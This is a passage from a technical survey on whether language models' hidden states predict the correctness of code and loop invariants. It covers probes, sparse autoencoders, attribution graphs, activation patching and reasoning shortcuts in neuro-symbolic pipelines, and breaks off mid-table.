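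| Difficulty of the problem | Compare right and wrong answers to the same problem | Needs problems with both outcomes |
| Style of the answer | Use right and wrong answers by the same writer | They can still differ in length or format |

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, applied the vocabulary control to probes that read only the prompt. On LiveCodeBench, the probes had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.91, depending on the model, while classifiers that used only word frequencies had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.86. The words in the prompt therefore predict much of a model's success on these tasks. The researchers also split the tasks by each model's release date, to limit the effect of tasks it might have seen in training.

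Their experiment on competition mathematics suggests that probes also detect something specific to the model. Each problem had a difficulty score based on the results of secondary school students. Probes predicted these scores well (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) and the model's own success rate less well (0.40 to 0.64). However, a probe trained on the model's results predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did.

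The model's own success also became harder to predict when it reasoned for longer. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation fell from 0.58 with little reasoning to 0.40 with a lot, although the model solved more problems. One possible reason is that the outcome then depends more on steps the model takes after the prompt, which is all the probe's prediction is based on. Another is that there are fewer failures to predict.

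### Hard problems and wrong answers

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates recognising a hard problem from recognising a wrong answer. If a test set contains several answers to each problem, then

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between problems),

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both answers belong to the same problem. A probe that reads only the prompt gives every answer to a problem the same score, so its AUC within problems is exactly 0.5. Di Cicco's experiment has one answer per task, which makes λ zero. Its AUC of 0.881 therefore measures only how well the probe ranks tasks.

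Bulut found that a probe's apparent success at predicting correctness came mostly from detecting hard problems. The test used 128 mathematics problems and 256 answers to each from a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A probe that used the hidden states after the first four tokens of an answer had an AUC of 0.849 when answers to all the problems were pooled. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, the same probe scored 0.496, no better than guessing. A score based only on how often the other 255 answers to the same problem were right had a pooled AUC of 0.981.

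A further search found strong early signals within only three of the 22 problems. In two of them, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. So even a signal within one problem may reflect the form of the answer rather than whether it is correct.

Campos and colleagues made the same comparison for code. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each write up to ten programs per task, in Python, C++ and Java. They trained probes on hidden states taken at the end of the prompt, at the end of the finished program, and when they later asked the model whether the program was correct.

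| Model | Moment | AUC, all programs | AUC within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Before writing | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | After writing | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | When asked | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Before writing | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss-20b | After writing | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| gpt-oss-20b | When asked | 0.851 | 0.772 |

Within-task scores from before the model writes any code should be exactly 0.5, so deviations of one or two hundredths are probably noise. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that had seen only the task ranked programs almost as well as one that had seen the finished code. For gpt-oss-20b, seeing the finished code improved the ranking a lot, and the probe could often tell a right program from a wrong one for the same task. That ability was partly specific to the programming language, since the probe's within-task AUC fell from 0.781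 to 0.623 when it was trained on one language and tested on another.

Hidden-state signals that predict correctness support different explanations of failure depending on whether they are measured before or after the model writes its answer. A signal before writing shows that this kind of problem is hard for this model. That fits the idea that the model lacks a fact the proof needs, or that the proof needs many facts. It cannot explain why GPT-4.1 solved some programs in one LORIS run and failed on them in another, because the prompt was the same each time.

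A signal that appears after the model has written its answer is about that particular answer. It fits the execution explanation, in which the model could have solved the instance but made a slip, provided the probe is detecting the slip and not the answer's length or format. The two signals can also occur together.

### A direction for correct code

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a signal in finished programs by comparing a right and a wrong program for the same task. Their method has five steps:

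1. Show the model a task with a correct program, and record the hidden state at the last token. Do the same with an incorrect program.
2. Subtract one hidden state from the other, and repeat this for other tasks.
3. Find the direction along which these differences vary most, using principal component analysis, and orient it so that correct programs tend to score higher.
4. Choose the layer that works best on a separate set of tasks.
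5. Score a new program by how far its hidden state lies along the direction.

The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the first test, they used the direction to pick the one correct program out of four. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use external libraries, this picked the correct program for 50% to 56% of the tasks, depending on the model. The best alternative that used the model's output, such as asking how confident it was, did so for 25% to 41%. On HumanEval, a set of simpler tasks, the direction scored 41% to 61% and the alternatives 29% to 41%.

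This test has a serious confound. The correct option was always the benchmark's reference solution, and language models had written the three wrong ones. When the researchers chose the program the model gave the highest average probability, they picked the reference on BigCodeBench only about 5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The reference solutions were evidently unusual text for the models, so a direction that detected unusual text could have scored well without any information about correctness.

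In the second test, each model wrote all ten candidates for a task itself, which removes this difference. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct. For the "benchmark pairs", the direction came from reference solutions paired with wrong programs that language models wrote. For the "synthetic pairs", one language model wrote both the right and the wrong programs.

| Model | HumanEval: random choice | HumanEval: benchmark pairs | HumanEval: synthetic pairs | BigCodeBench: random choice | BigCodeBench: benchmark pairs | BigCodeBench: synthetic pairs |
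|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 38.0% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen | 64.5% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| CodeLlama | 35.5% | 35.5% | 31.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| OpenCoder | 76.9% | 63.6% | 80.2% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 8.4% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction from benchmark pairs did worse than a random choice for all four models, although it had done well when the correct program was the reference. The direction from synthetic pairs scored near or below chance for most models in the four-way test but gave better rankings of a model's own programs. We would expect this if the direction from benchmark pairs detected reference solutions. The evidence is limited because one percentage point on BigCodeBench is fewer than four tasks, and few of the paper's ranking comparisons were statistically significant.

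Even the best result in the table, Qwen's 85.1% on HumanEval, only equals Qwen's score from a single attempt at a less random setting. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues leave open whether the direction reflects the logic of a program or surface patterns that tend to accompany correct code.

### Programs that differ in one fault

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, examined this question with the same four models. They first computed the direction with 576 combinations of method, data and model. Subtracting the average hidden state of incorrect programs from that of correct ones generally worked better than principal component analysis. No other choice was consistently best. With one version of the method, averaging the hidden states over the whole program gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, and using only the last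 token gave 48% to 54%. The last token did better on HumanEval. Because the results depend on these choices, one low score is weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

The researchers then made pairs of programs that differ in a single fault. They automatically applied one of 20 small edits to a reference solution, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a statement, and kept the versions that failed the tests. The correct and incorrect programs in each pair have almost the same style, so style can't distinguish them.

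| Test | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from single-fault pairs, telling new solutions from their faulty copies | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| Direction from single-fault pairs, choosing among four separately written programs | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Direction from the original pairs, choosing among the same four programs | 56.7% | 52.8% |

The single-fault direction recognised new faulty copies, but on BigCodeBench it did worse than random guessing when choosing among separately written programs. About 13 points of the shortfall came from using single-fault pairs to choose the layer. When the researchers used the benchmark's own programs to choose the layer, the score rose to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. They conclude that distinguishing a program from its faulty copy and judging an independent attempt are different abilities.

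Style may account for part of the remaining gap, since the original pairs reveal which program is the reference and the single-fault pairs do not. The researchers had another model rewrite the faulty programs while keeping the fault, but adding these rewrites left the BigCodeBench score at 19.0%, which counts against this explanation. However, the rewrites still start from the reference solution and may resemble it more than independent attempts would.

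Seeded faults can also look unnatural. Deleting a statement may leave a variable undefined, for example, and a probe could detect that without any information about what the program should do. The same problem arises when training probes on invariants. King and Koutavas's mutated invariants would be convenient training data, but a probe that learned to spot those mutations might miss the errors that models make on their own.

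### What carries over to invariants and certificates

Searches of preprints found no probe that predicts whether an invariant, a certificate or a formal proof is correct, though one may exist. The closest work is on proofs in Lean. *LeanProgress* (2025) trains a separate model to predict from a proof's text how many steps remain, and *VERITAS* (2026) uses a critic to estimate whether a partial proof can be finished in a few steps. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) changes a model's hidden states to guide its next step, but does not use them to predict success.

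The results for code are therefore only indirect evidence about invariants. A program counts as correct in these studies if it passes a finite set of tests, while an invariant must hold in every execution and be inductive. The proposal "x ≠ 700" would pass any number of tests on the program that keeps adding 7, but it fails the preservation condition. Nothing in the test results would train a probe to make that distinction. If timeouts count as failures, a probe on the prompt may learn which programs are hard for the solver.

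A better experiment would use an open model and only those instances for which the model wrote both accepted and refuted proposals. It would train a separate probe for each condition, because a proposal that fails at the start is wrong in a different way from one that is too weak. It would test the probes on instances not used in training and compare proposals only within the same instance.

Researchers could find out what a signal at the end of the prompt consists of by subtracting the effects of measurable properties, such as the number of loops and the time a solver needs to check a known invariant. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes this kind of subtraction for features of planning problems.

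If most failures are slips, a probe at the end of the proposal should score "x mod 7 = 3" above "x mod 7 = 5" for the program that starts at 3, and do equally well on other programs with other remainders. If the model lacks the idea of using remainders, it will rarely write either proposal, and a probe may be able to predict the failure only from the hidden states at the prompt. Neither probe would identify the missing idea, because a probe finds only the property that its labels describe. One way to look for the idea is to use sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into features without such labels.

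## Tracing the internal computation behind a correct or incorrect answer

A feature inside a model can predict correct answers even if the model doesn't use it, just as a probe's score can. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active each time a model solves the program that keeps adding 7. It may carry the remainder that the model needs, or it may respond to short programs, which the model also tends to solve. Researchers can test this by intervening, which means changing the feature and seeing how the answer changes. If the feature carries the remainder, removing it should disrupt the proposal "x mod 7 = 3" but not "x > 0". If it responds to short programs, removing it should not affect proposals about remainders more than other proposals.

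Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden states while the model writes, and ablation removes that direction. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) used patching to study addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. In an experiment of this kind, researchers run the model once on 12 + 30 and once on 45 + 30, copy the hidden state at 12 from the first run into the second, and measure how much the model's score for 42 rises.

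Any large enough disturbance will change an answer, so an intervention needs a control, such as an equally large change to a random feature.

### Features found with a sparse autoencoder

Each number in a hidden state helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these things. It converts the hidden state into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up one direction for each nonzero entry. It is trained to rebuild the hidden state accurately while keeping few entries nonzero. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers guess its meaning from the text that activates it.

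In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) applied existing sparse autoencoders to Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model wrote one program for each problem in MBPP, a set of about 1,000 simple Python problems with three tests each. They recorded the autoencoder features at the last token of the prompt and discarded any that were active on more than 2% of general text.

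They then searched all 26 layers for features. To predict success or failure, they chose the features whose average strength differed most between the two outcomes, relative to the spread in strength. For steering, they chose the features that were active much more often before one outcome than before the other.

The table shows how well the two prediction features worked. Precision is the share of a feature's predictions that were right, recall is the share of actual cases it found, and F1 combines the two. The last column is our calculation for a rule that always makes the same prediction, assuming the overall pass rate of 29.9%.

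| Prediction | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the constant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program will fail | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| The program will pass | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code. The last column suggests a simpler explanation for this difference, that most of the programs failed. The feature for failure does no better than predicting failure every time, while the feature for success does slightly better than predicting success every time. Both have an AUC of about 0.6, and because both come from the prompt, they can detect only that a problem is hard.

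The same issue affects two other results. The F1 for failure rose to 0.986 when the researchers made the model's output more random, but always predicting failure would reach that score if about 97% of the programs failed. In the chat version of the model, which passed 38.4% of the problems, the feature's F1 was 0.772, compared with 0.762 for always predicting failure. This small difference is weak evidence that the feature kept its meaning after the additional training.

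Steering is a better test, since a constant rule can't repair a program. Adding the direction for correct code fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs, significantly more than the control feature did. In one case, the model's original program returned a count of 0 for every letter in a string, and after steering the model wrote a loop that counted them. But the same steering broke 14.66% of the correct programs. Out of 1,000 programs, it would fix about 28 and break about 44. In the chat version, steering still fixed 2.93% of the wrong programs.

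Tahimic and Cheng also changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write this direction into its hidden states. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, while doing the same to the control feature broke 19.0%. The broken outputs were often comments or empty text. The model therefore needs the direction to write code at all, but the result doesn't show that the direction separates correct code from incorrect code.

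Steering with the feature for incorrect code failed. Adding the feature made the model repeat the digit 8, and removing it fixed 2.2% of the wrong programs, while the control fixed 5.5%.

### Attribution graphs for lines of code

Individual features reveal little about how a model gets from a program to an answer. An attribution graph is meant to show this by mapping which features influenced which others. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each step of a model's written reasoning. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds one for each line of a program.

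Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each token's hidden state separately. CodeCircuit builds a graph in four steps:

1. It runs the model on the text and replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP's output using a few active features.
2. It adds an "error node" wherever the imitation differs from the real output, so that the totals match the original run.
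3. It keeps attention fixed as it was in that run. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes, and each contribution becomes an edge in the graph.
4. It removes nodes and edges that have little influence on the model's next token.

He and colleagues describe each graph by properties such as the number of active features, the influence of the error nodes, the density of connections, and how much influence passes through a few central nodes. A classifier made of small decision trees then predicts whether the line is correct. No single property cleanly separates correct lines from incorrect ones. For example, the number of active features differed between the two groups by about half a standard deviation. Many incorrect lines had graphs much like those of correct lines.

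The experiments used the chat version of Gemma-2-2b on MBPP problems in three programming languages. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test language. The last column shows the best of eight alternatives, such as the model's confidence in its next token.

| Tested on | Trained on Python | Trained on Java | Trained on C++ | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.799 | 0.554 | 0.532 | 0.514 |
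| Java | 0.622 | 0.681 | 0.587 | 0.575 |
| C++ | 0.571 | 0.593 | 0.722 | 0.591 |

The graphs clearly did better than the alternatives when the classifier was trained and tested on the same language. Even then, catching 95% of the incorrect Python lines would also flag 78% of the correct ones. He et al. also conclude that errors leave universal signatures across languages, but most scores on a language the classifier wasn't trained on are close to guessing.

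The labels raise a more serious problem. GPT-4o judged the lines and was told to mark every line after the first violation as wrong too. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong, even if nothing is wrong with them. Later lines also have more text before them, which tends to activate more features. The classifier may thus have partly learned how far down the program a line is. This would also help explain why the AUC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs got longer. None of the eight alternatives used the line number, the obvious control.

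To test whether the graphs show causes, He and colleagues examined a binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range between two positions, low and high. The model wrote "high = mid" instead of "high = mid - 1". If the list contains only 5 and the target is 3, then low, high and mid are all 0, the faulty line changes nothing, and the loop never ends. Using the graph, the researchers identified one feature in the middle layers, which they interpret as a "greedy matching" tendency. When they set it to zero, the model wrote the correct line.

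This intervention had the predicted result, but it is a single case. The model may have given the two versions nearly equal probabilities, in which case many other changes would also have switched its answer. He et al. mention other errors they repaired by strengthening features, but they give no success rate or comparison with random features. Without those figures, the graphs remain mainly a way to predict errors.

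### What the substitute models miss

Both methods analyse an approximation of the model, which may miss the part that matters. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for a property relevant to invariants, the role a variable plays in a program. A "stepper" moves through a predictable sequence, such as 3, 10, 17. A "gatherer" accumulates values, as a running total of inputs does.

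The researchers edited programs so that a variable lost its role, then checked whether a probe scored the original higher than the edited version. Probes on the real hidden states did so for 81% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the model. Probes on hidden states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder were 4 to 12 percentage points worse, so the autoencoders had lost some of the information about what the variables do.

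An attribution graph puts whatever its features fail to reconstruct into error nodes. We can measure the influence of these nodes but not interpret them. The graph also holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain how they were computed. If a model fails because it attended to the update of the wrong variable, the graph can show what followed from that mistake but not why the model attended to that update.

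The features that remain can also be hard to interpret. Tahimic and Cheng's feature for failure promotes words for "none" and also unrelated words in several languages. To save computing resources, CodeCircuit skips prompts longer than 550 characters. That limit would exclude many of the C programs in the *Quokka* experiments, which average 53 lines.

### Variables, numbers and program state

To find an invariant for the program that adds 7, a model has to identify how x changes, calculate a remainder, and determine that the remainder stays the same after every pass. Researchers have studied parts of this process separately.

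Vasson and colleagues looked for variable roles in the hidden states of five open models, using code from 126,926 files. Probes distinguished variables with a given role from similar variables without it, with an average AUC of about 0.91. Giving the variables neutral names lowered the AUC by less than two points, so the models weren't relying mainly on names such as "total". But after an edit removed a role, the probes still classified the variable as having it about 70% of the time. The hidden states seem to respond both to what a variable does and to code that merely looks typical of the role.

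Interventions on these roles were less successful. Removing a role's feature from Gemma 3 12B made the role disappear in 131 of 187 cases, but the resulting program passed its tests in only 15 of them. When the researchers counted a removal as a success only if the program also passed its tests, the chosen features had no clear advantage over random ones.

The evidence on arithmetic is stronger. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its positions on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In GPT-J, an older open model, attention brings both numbers to the last token, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 combine them much like adding hours on a clock, and later layers turn the result into an answer. Patching in a mathematical description of these circles worked almost as well as patching in the full hidden state. In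 *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and could change one digit of an answer by intervening on one group. A fault in one group could produce an error like writing 98 for 99.

A number's position on a circle that repeats every 10 gives its remainder on division by 10, so these models already represent some remainders, though probably not the remainder on division by 7. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters and tested whether a probe could read remainders from the models' initial representations of numbers. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 96 for division by 2, 64 for 5 and 85 for 10, but close to 0 for 3, 7 and 9. The decimal system makes remainders for 2, 5 and 10 easier to learn, and models trained to add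 in base 15 instead learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15.

This suggests that a model should handle "x mod 10 = 3" more easily than "x mod 7 = 3", even though the proofs are the same. The prediction is uncertain because a model can still calculate a remainder in later layers or in writing. It hardly needs to in our example, since dividing 3 by either 7 or 10 leaves a remainder of 3.

Probes for remainders also need to be compared with the same probes on an untrained network. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained small models on numbers written digit by digit and found that a probe could read some remainders just as well from an untrained network. In base 8, for instance, the remainder on division by 8 is the last digit. A successful probe for such a remainder doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

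### Why the same calculation succeeds in one form and fails in another

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as formulas, word problems and Python code. They identified a small set of neurons that matter for all three forms. For calculations that Llama-3-8B got right as code or a word problem but wrong as a formula, they copied these neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the values of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the values of random neurons corrected almost none.

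Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model has one shared mechanism, which the failed runs did not activate properly. This would fit the execution explanation. However, they copied neuron activations from layer 16 upward at the last token, and probes could decode the finished answer at that token from layer 19 onward. The patch may therefore have supplied the answer itself instead of repairing the calculation.

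Following a program takes more than one calculation. *Thinking Machines* (2025) argues, without an experiment, that models reconstruct a program's state from patterns in code rather than simulating execution. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies the question by having models report where each object ends up after a sequence of rearrangements. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) points out that a model that writes out its steps can also look up the earlier state in its own text.

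*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to invariants. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. Some programs contain a loop, and others write out each pass in sequence. At each layer, the researchers tested whether a probe could read the answer from the hidden state. They also copied that hidden state into a prompt that contained the question but not the program, then ran the remaining layers. If the model favoured the right digit, the hidden state held the answer in a form those layers could use.

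On average, an answer became usable 10.7 layers after it became readable. Wrong answers arose in two ways:

- **The answer never became usable.** This happened in 19.1% of programs with one level of function calls and 57.4% of those with three.
- **The answer became usable, but later layers changed it.** This happened in 25.4% of programs with two arithmetic steps and 47.5% of those with four. Across all kinds of programs, putting the earlier hidden state back into a later layer corrected 47.8% of such failures.

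Answers became readable at about the same layer for loops and for spelled-out passes, but they became usable more often for loops. This is surprising if the model simulates each pass, because the spelled-out version already does part of that work. The result fits better with the view that models rely on familiar patterns.

For programs where two variables depend on each other, Chen and colleagues traced part of the difference in the model's performance on the loop and spelled-out versions to two late layers. They copied those layers' MLP outputs from the model's run on the loop version into its run on the spelled-out version. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the model's score for the right answer but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying outputs from a random program instead closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected none.

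The table compares these results with the abilities that finding an invariant requires.

| Ability | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising how a variable changes | Roles such as "stepper" in hidden states | The size of the step, and an intervention that works |
| Calculating with remainders | Circles for 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Remainders for other numbers |
| Following the state through several passes | Loops with single-digit answers | Loops of unknown length |
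| Stating what holds after any number of passes | None found | Everything |
| Checking that a pass preserves a statement | None found | Everything |

The last two abilities are the ones that separate finding an invariant from running a program.

### Questions that an experiment could answer

Three questions about these missing abilities can be put in a form that an experiment could settle.

1. **Does the model represent the update rule?** If so, a probe should be able to read the step size from the hidden states of new programs better than from an untrained network or from the text alone. Changing that representation should then change the invariant accordingly.
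2. **Does the model compute preservation, or only recall the usual form?** A researcher could ask whether "x mod 7 = 3" survives a pass that adds 7, multiplies by 7 or multiplies by 8. It survives when the pass adds 7 but not when it multiplies by 7, which makes the remainder 0. It also survives multiplication by 8, because 8x is 7x + x. A model that only associates the number 7 with "mod 7" should get the two multiplications wrong. If the model gets all three right, patching the update from one program into another should reverse its verdict where the verdicts differ.
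3. **Where does a failed instance diverge from a similar solved one?** A researcher could copy hidden states from the solved run into the failed one, one layer and token at a time, and look for the earliest place where this repairs the answer.

The third experiment has to rule out the possibility that the patch delivers a finished answer, as it may have done in Naganna and colleagues' study. Suppose the model fails on a loop that starts at 17 and adds 7, where the correct remainder is 3. The patch could come from a solved program that starts at 18, where the remainder is 4. If the patched model writes 4, the patch has carried over the other program's answer, but if it writes 3, the patch has repaired the model's own calculation.

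### Swapping the step size between two loops

The first question also suggests a simple patching experiment. A search found no study that patches a model while it writes an invariant, so the proposal below is untested.

In two example programs, x starts at 17 and the claim is that x is never 700. One program adds 7 to x in each pass and the other adds 5. Both claims are true, and the invariants are "x mod 7 = 3" and "x mod 5 = 2". The programs differ in one digit, so their tokens line up and a researcher can copy hidden states between matching positions.

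After confirming that the model solves both programs, the researcher copies hidden states from the run that adds 5 into the run that adds 7. Copies at later layers and later tokens show where the information about the step size has gone, whereas copying at the digit itself in the first layer would be almost the same as editing the program.

If a copied state contains the step size, the model should write "x mod 5 = 2". A checker would refute this invariant for the program the model is reading, because one pass takes x from 17 to 24, and 24 mod 5 is 4. If the model writes "x mod 5 = 3", the patch has changed the divisor but not the remainder, so the model probably handles the two separately. As a control, the researcher would copy states from a program with the same step but different variable names, which should leave the invariant unchanged.

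A model could pass this test by copying the digit from the program into a familiar template. A second pair of programs would prevent that. In both, x again starts at 17, but the update is "x = x + 7 - 1" in one and "x = x + 7 - 2" in the other. The steps are 6 and 5, neither of which appears in the text, and the invariants are "x mod 6 = 5" and "x mod 5 = 2". The model can get these right only by working out the step. If patching then switches one invariant to the other, the copied state probably contains the step or the information needed to calculate it.

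Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* that this kind of experiment is practical for code. They wrote 45 sets of short Python programs that differ in one or two small edits and have matching tokens. In some programs, a name or comment contradicts the code, such as "odd" where the code selects even numbers. Four open models often followed the misleading words. Using patching, the researchers found the relevant information at the edited words in early layers, at a few tokens between those words and the end of the prompt in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. Information about the step size may move through the model in a similar way.

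The proposed experiment would be easiest to interpret in a model that answers immediately. A model that first writes out its reasoning can reread the original step in the program or in its own text and undo the effect of the patch. The experiment also requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot run it on the closed models that write the best invariants.

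## What systems with explicit symbolic stages would and would not reveal

An alternative to patching is to build a system that writes its intermediate results as explicit symbols, which anyone can read and change. In a neuro-symbolic system, neural networks produce these symbols and a logical procedure then processes them.

### A pipeline for invariants in five stages

Existing tools already contain most of the parts for such a system. Combined, they would find an invariant in five stages:

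1. **Extract facts.** List what the program does, such as "x starts at 3" and "each pass adds 7".
2. **Choose a form.** Pick a pattern with blanks, such as "x mod m = r".
3. **Fill in the numbers.** Calculate m and r from the facts, or have a solver find them.
4. **Combine clauses.** Join the finished statements with "and" or "or".
5. **Check.** Test the start, preservation and exit conditions.

*Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications* (2025) describes a tool that covers the first two stages. It runs the program on symbolic values, uses the results to build partly completed templates, and has a language model fill in only the open parts. One template states that a variable the loop never changes keeps its original value. For the third stage, *A Fresh Look at Best Inductive Loop Invariant Synthesis for Bit-Vector Relations* (2026) describes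 the common method of fixing a template, turning the conditions on an invariant into constraints on the template's blanks, and solving those constraints. SLyM similarly separates the form of a Lyapunov function from its numbers.

The table shows five runs of the pipeline on the program that starts x at 3 and keeps adding 7, where the claim is that x is never 700.

| What goes wrong | Extracted start and step | Form | Proposal | Result of the check |
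|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 and 7 | x mod step = r | x mod 7 = 3 | Accepted |
| Step misread | 3 and 5 | x mod step = r | x mod 5 = 3 | Fails preservation, since 3 leads to 10 |
| Unsuitable form | 3 and 7 | x ≥ c | x ≥ 3 | Fails exit, since it allows 700 |
| Wrong number | 3 and 7 | x mod step = r | x mod 7 = 5 | Fails start, since 3 leaves remainder 3 |
| Start misread | 10 and 7 | x mod step = r | x mod 7 = 3 | Accepted |

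The proposal "x mod 5 = 3" alone does not show whether the system misread the step or read it correctly and then chose the wrong divisor. The trace, which records all the intermediate symbols, shows that the system misread the step, because it contains the false fact "step = 5".

A solver can also show whether a failed invariant has the wrong form or only the wrong number. For "x ≥ c", the start condition requires c to be at most 3, and the exit condition requires c to be more than 700. No value of c meets both, so the form is wrong. For "x mod 7 = r", r = 3 works, so in "x mod 7 = 5" only the number is wrong.

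This test can mislead if an earlier stage has failed. If the step were misread as 5, the solver would find that "x mod 5 = r" fails for every r, because each pass changes the remainder by 2. The form would then seem wrong, although the error is in the facts. The pipeline should therefore check the facts first. A solver can test "step = 5" by looking for a pass that changes x by some other amount, and it will find the pass from 3 to 10.

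*LimICE* shows how to make the fourth stage easier to inspect. It builds an invariant as an ordered sequence of lemmas. Each lemma must hold at the start, and the loop must preserve it whenever the earlier lemmas also hold. If the search stops early, the accepted lemmas are still true, and they show how much of the proof was complete.

Suppose LimICE first tries "x ≠ 700" on the program that adds 7. The solver rejects it and returns the pair 693 and 700 as a counterexample. If LimICE later accepts the lemma "x mod 7 = 3", it can discard that pair, because the lemma rules out 693. LimICE solved 349 of 367 linear problems and 47 of 50 nonlinear ones. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, it still solved 326 of the linear problems and 32 of the nonlinear ones. A system with explicit stages can therefore have a high success rate, at least on these benchmarks.

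### A correct invariant from a false fact

In the last run in the table, the system misreads the starting value as 10. Since 10 also leaves remainder 3 on division by 7, the proposal is still "x mod 7 = 3". The checker compares the proposal with the program, not with the extracted facts, so it accepts the proposal. The proof is valid even though the trace contains a false statement. The same would happen if the system misread "x + 7" as "x − 7", because subtracting 7 also leaves the remainder unchanged.

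The false fact can cause a failure later. If the next claim is that x never falls below 3, a suitable form is "x ≥ start". The system would propose "x ≥ 10", which is false for x's actual starting value. Anyone who had taken the first success as evidence that the system reads starting values correctly would find this failure puzzling.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases reasoning shortcuts. Its main example is a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop every time. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into pedestrians.

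### Why right answers cannot rule out shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues analyse systems in which a network f maps an input x to symbols and a fixed rule β maps the symbols to an answer. People usually train f on inputs and final answers, without labels for the symbols, so any network for which β(f(x)) is always right gets a perfect score. If β gives the same answer for two different sets of symbols, several networks can get a perfect score, and the one with the intended symbols can't be identified even with unlimited data of this kind. In our pipeline, β turns the start and step into a proposal, and with a step of 7, it gives the same proposal for a start of 3 as for a start of 10.

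The rule β and the training data determine the number of possible shortcuts. Let g be the true symbols for an input, and let α be a mapping from symbols to symbols. The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, minus one for the mapping that changes nothing.

The driving rule has four possible inputs: only a pedestrian, only a red light, both, or neither. The input with neither must keep its symbols, because it is the only one for which the car may go. Each of the other three can take the symbols of any of those three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings. One of these is correct, and the other 26 are shortcuts. All 26 remain possible even if the training data cover all four inputs.

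More varied data can remove shortcuts. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading. The number of shortcuts also depends on the training objective and on which mappings the network can learn.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task has any shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Checking whether two symbols can be swapped is not enough, because some shortcuts exchange three or more symbols in a cycle.

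### Remedies, and what is different about programs

Marconato and colleagues review ten ways to reduce shortcuts. The table shows six of them.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols in the training data | Penalises false symbols directly | Labels are expensive and may have to cover every combination |
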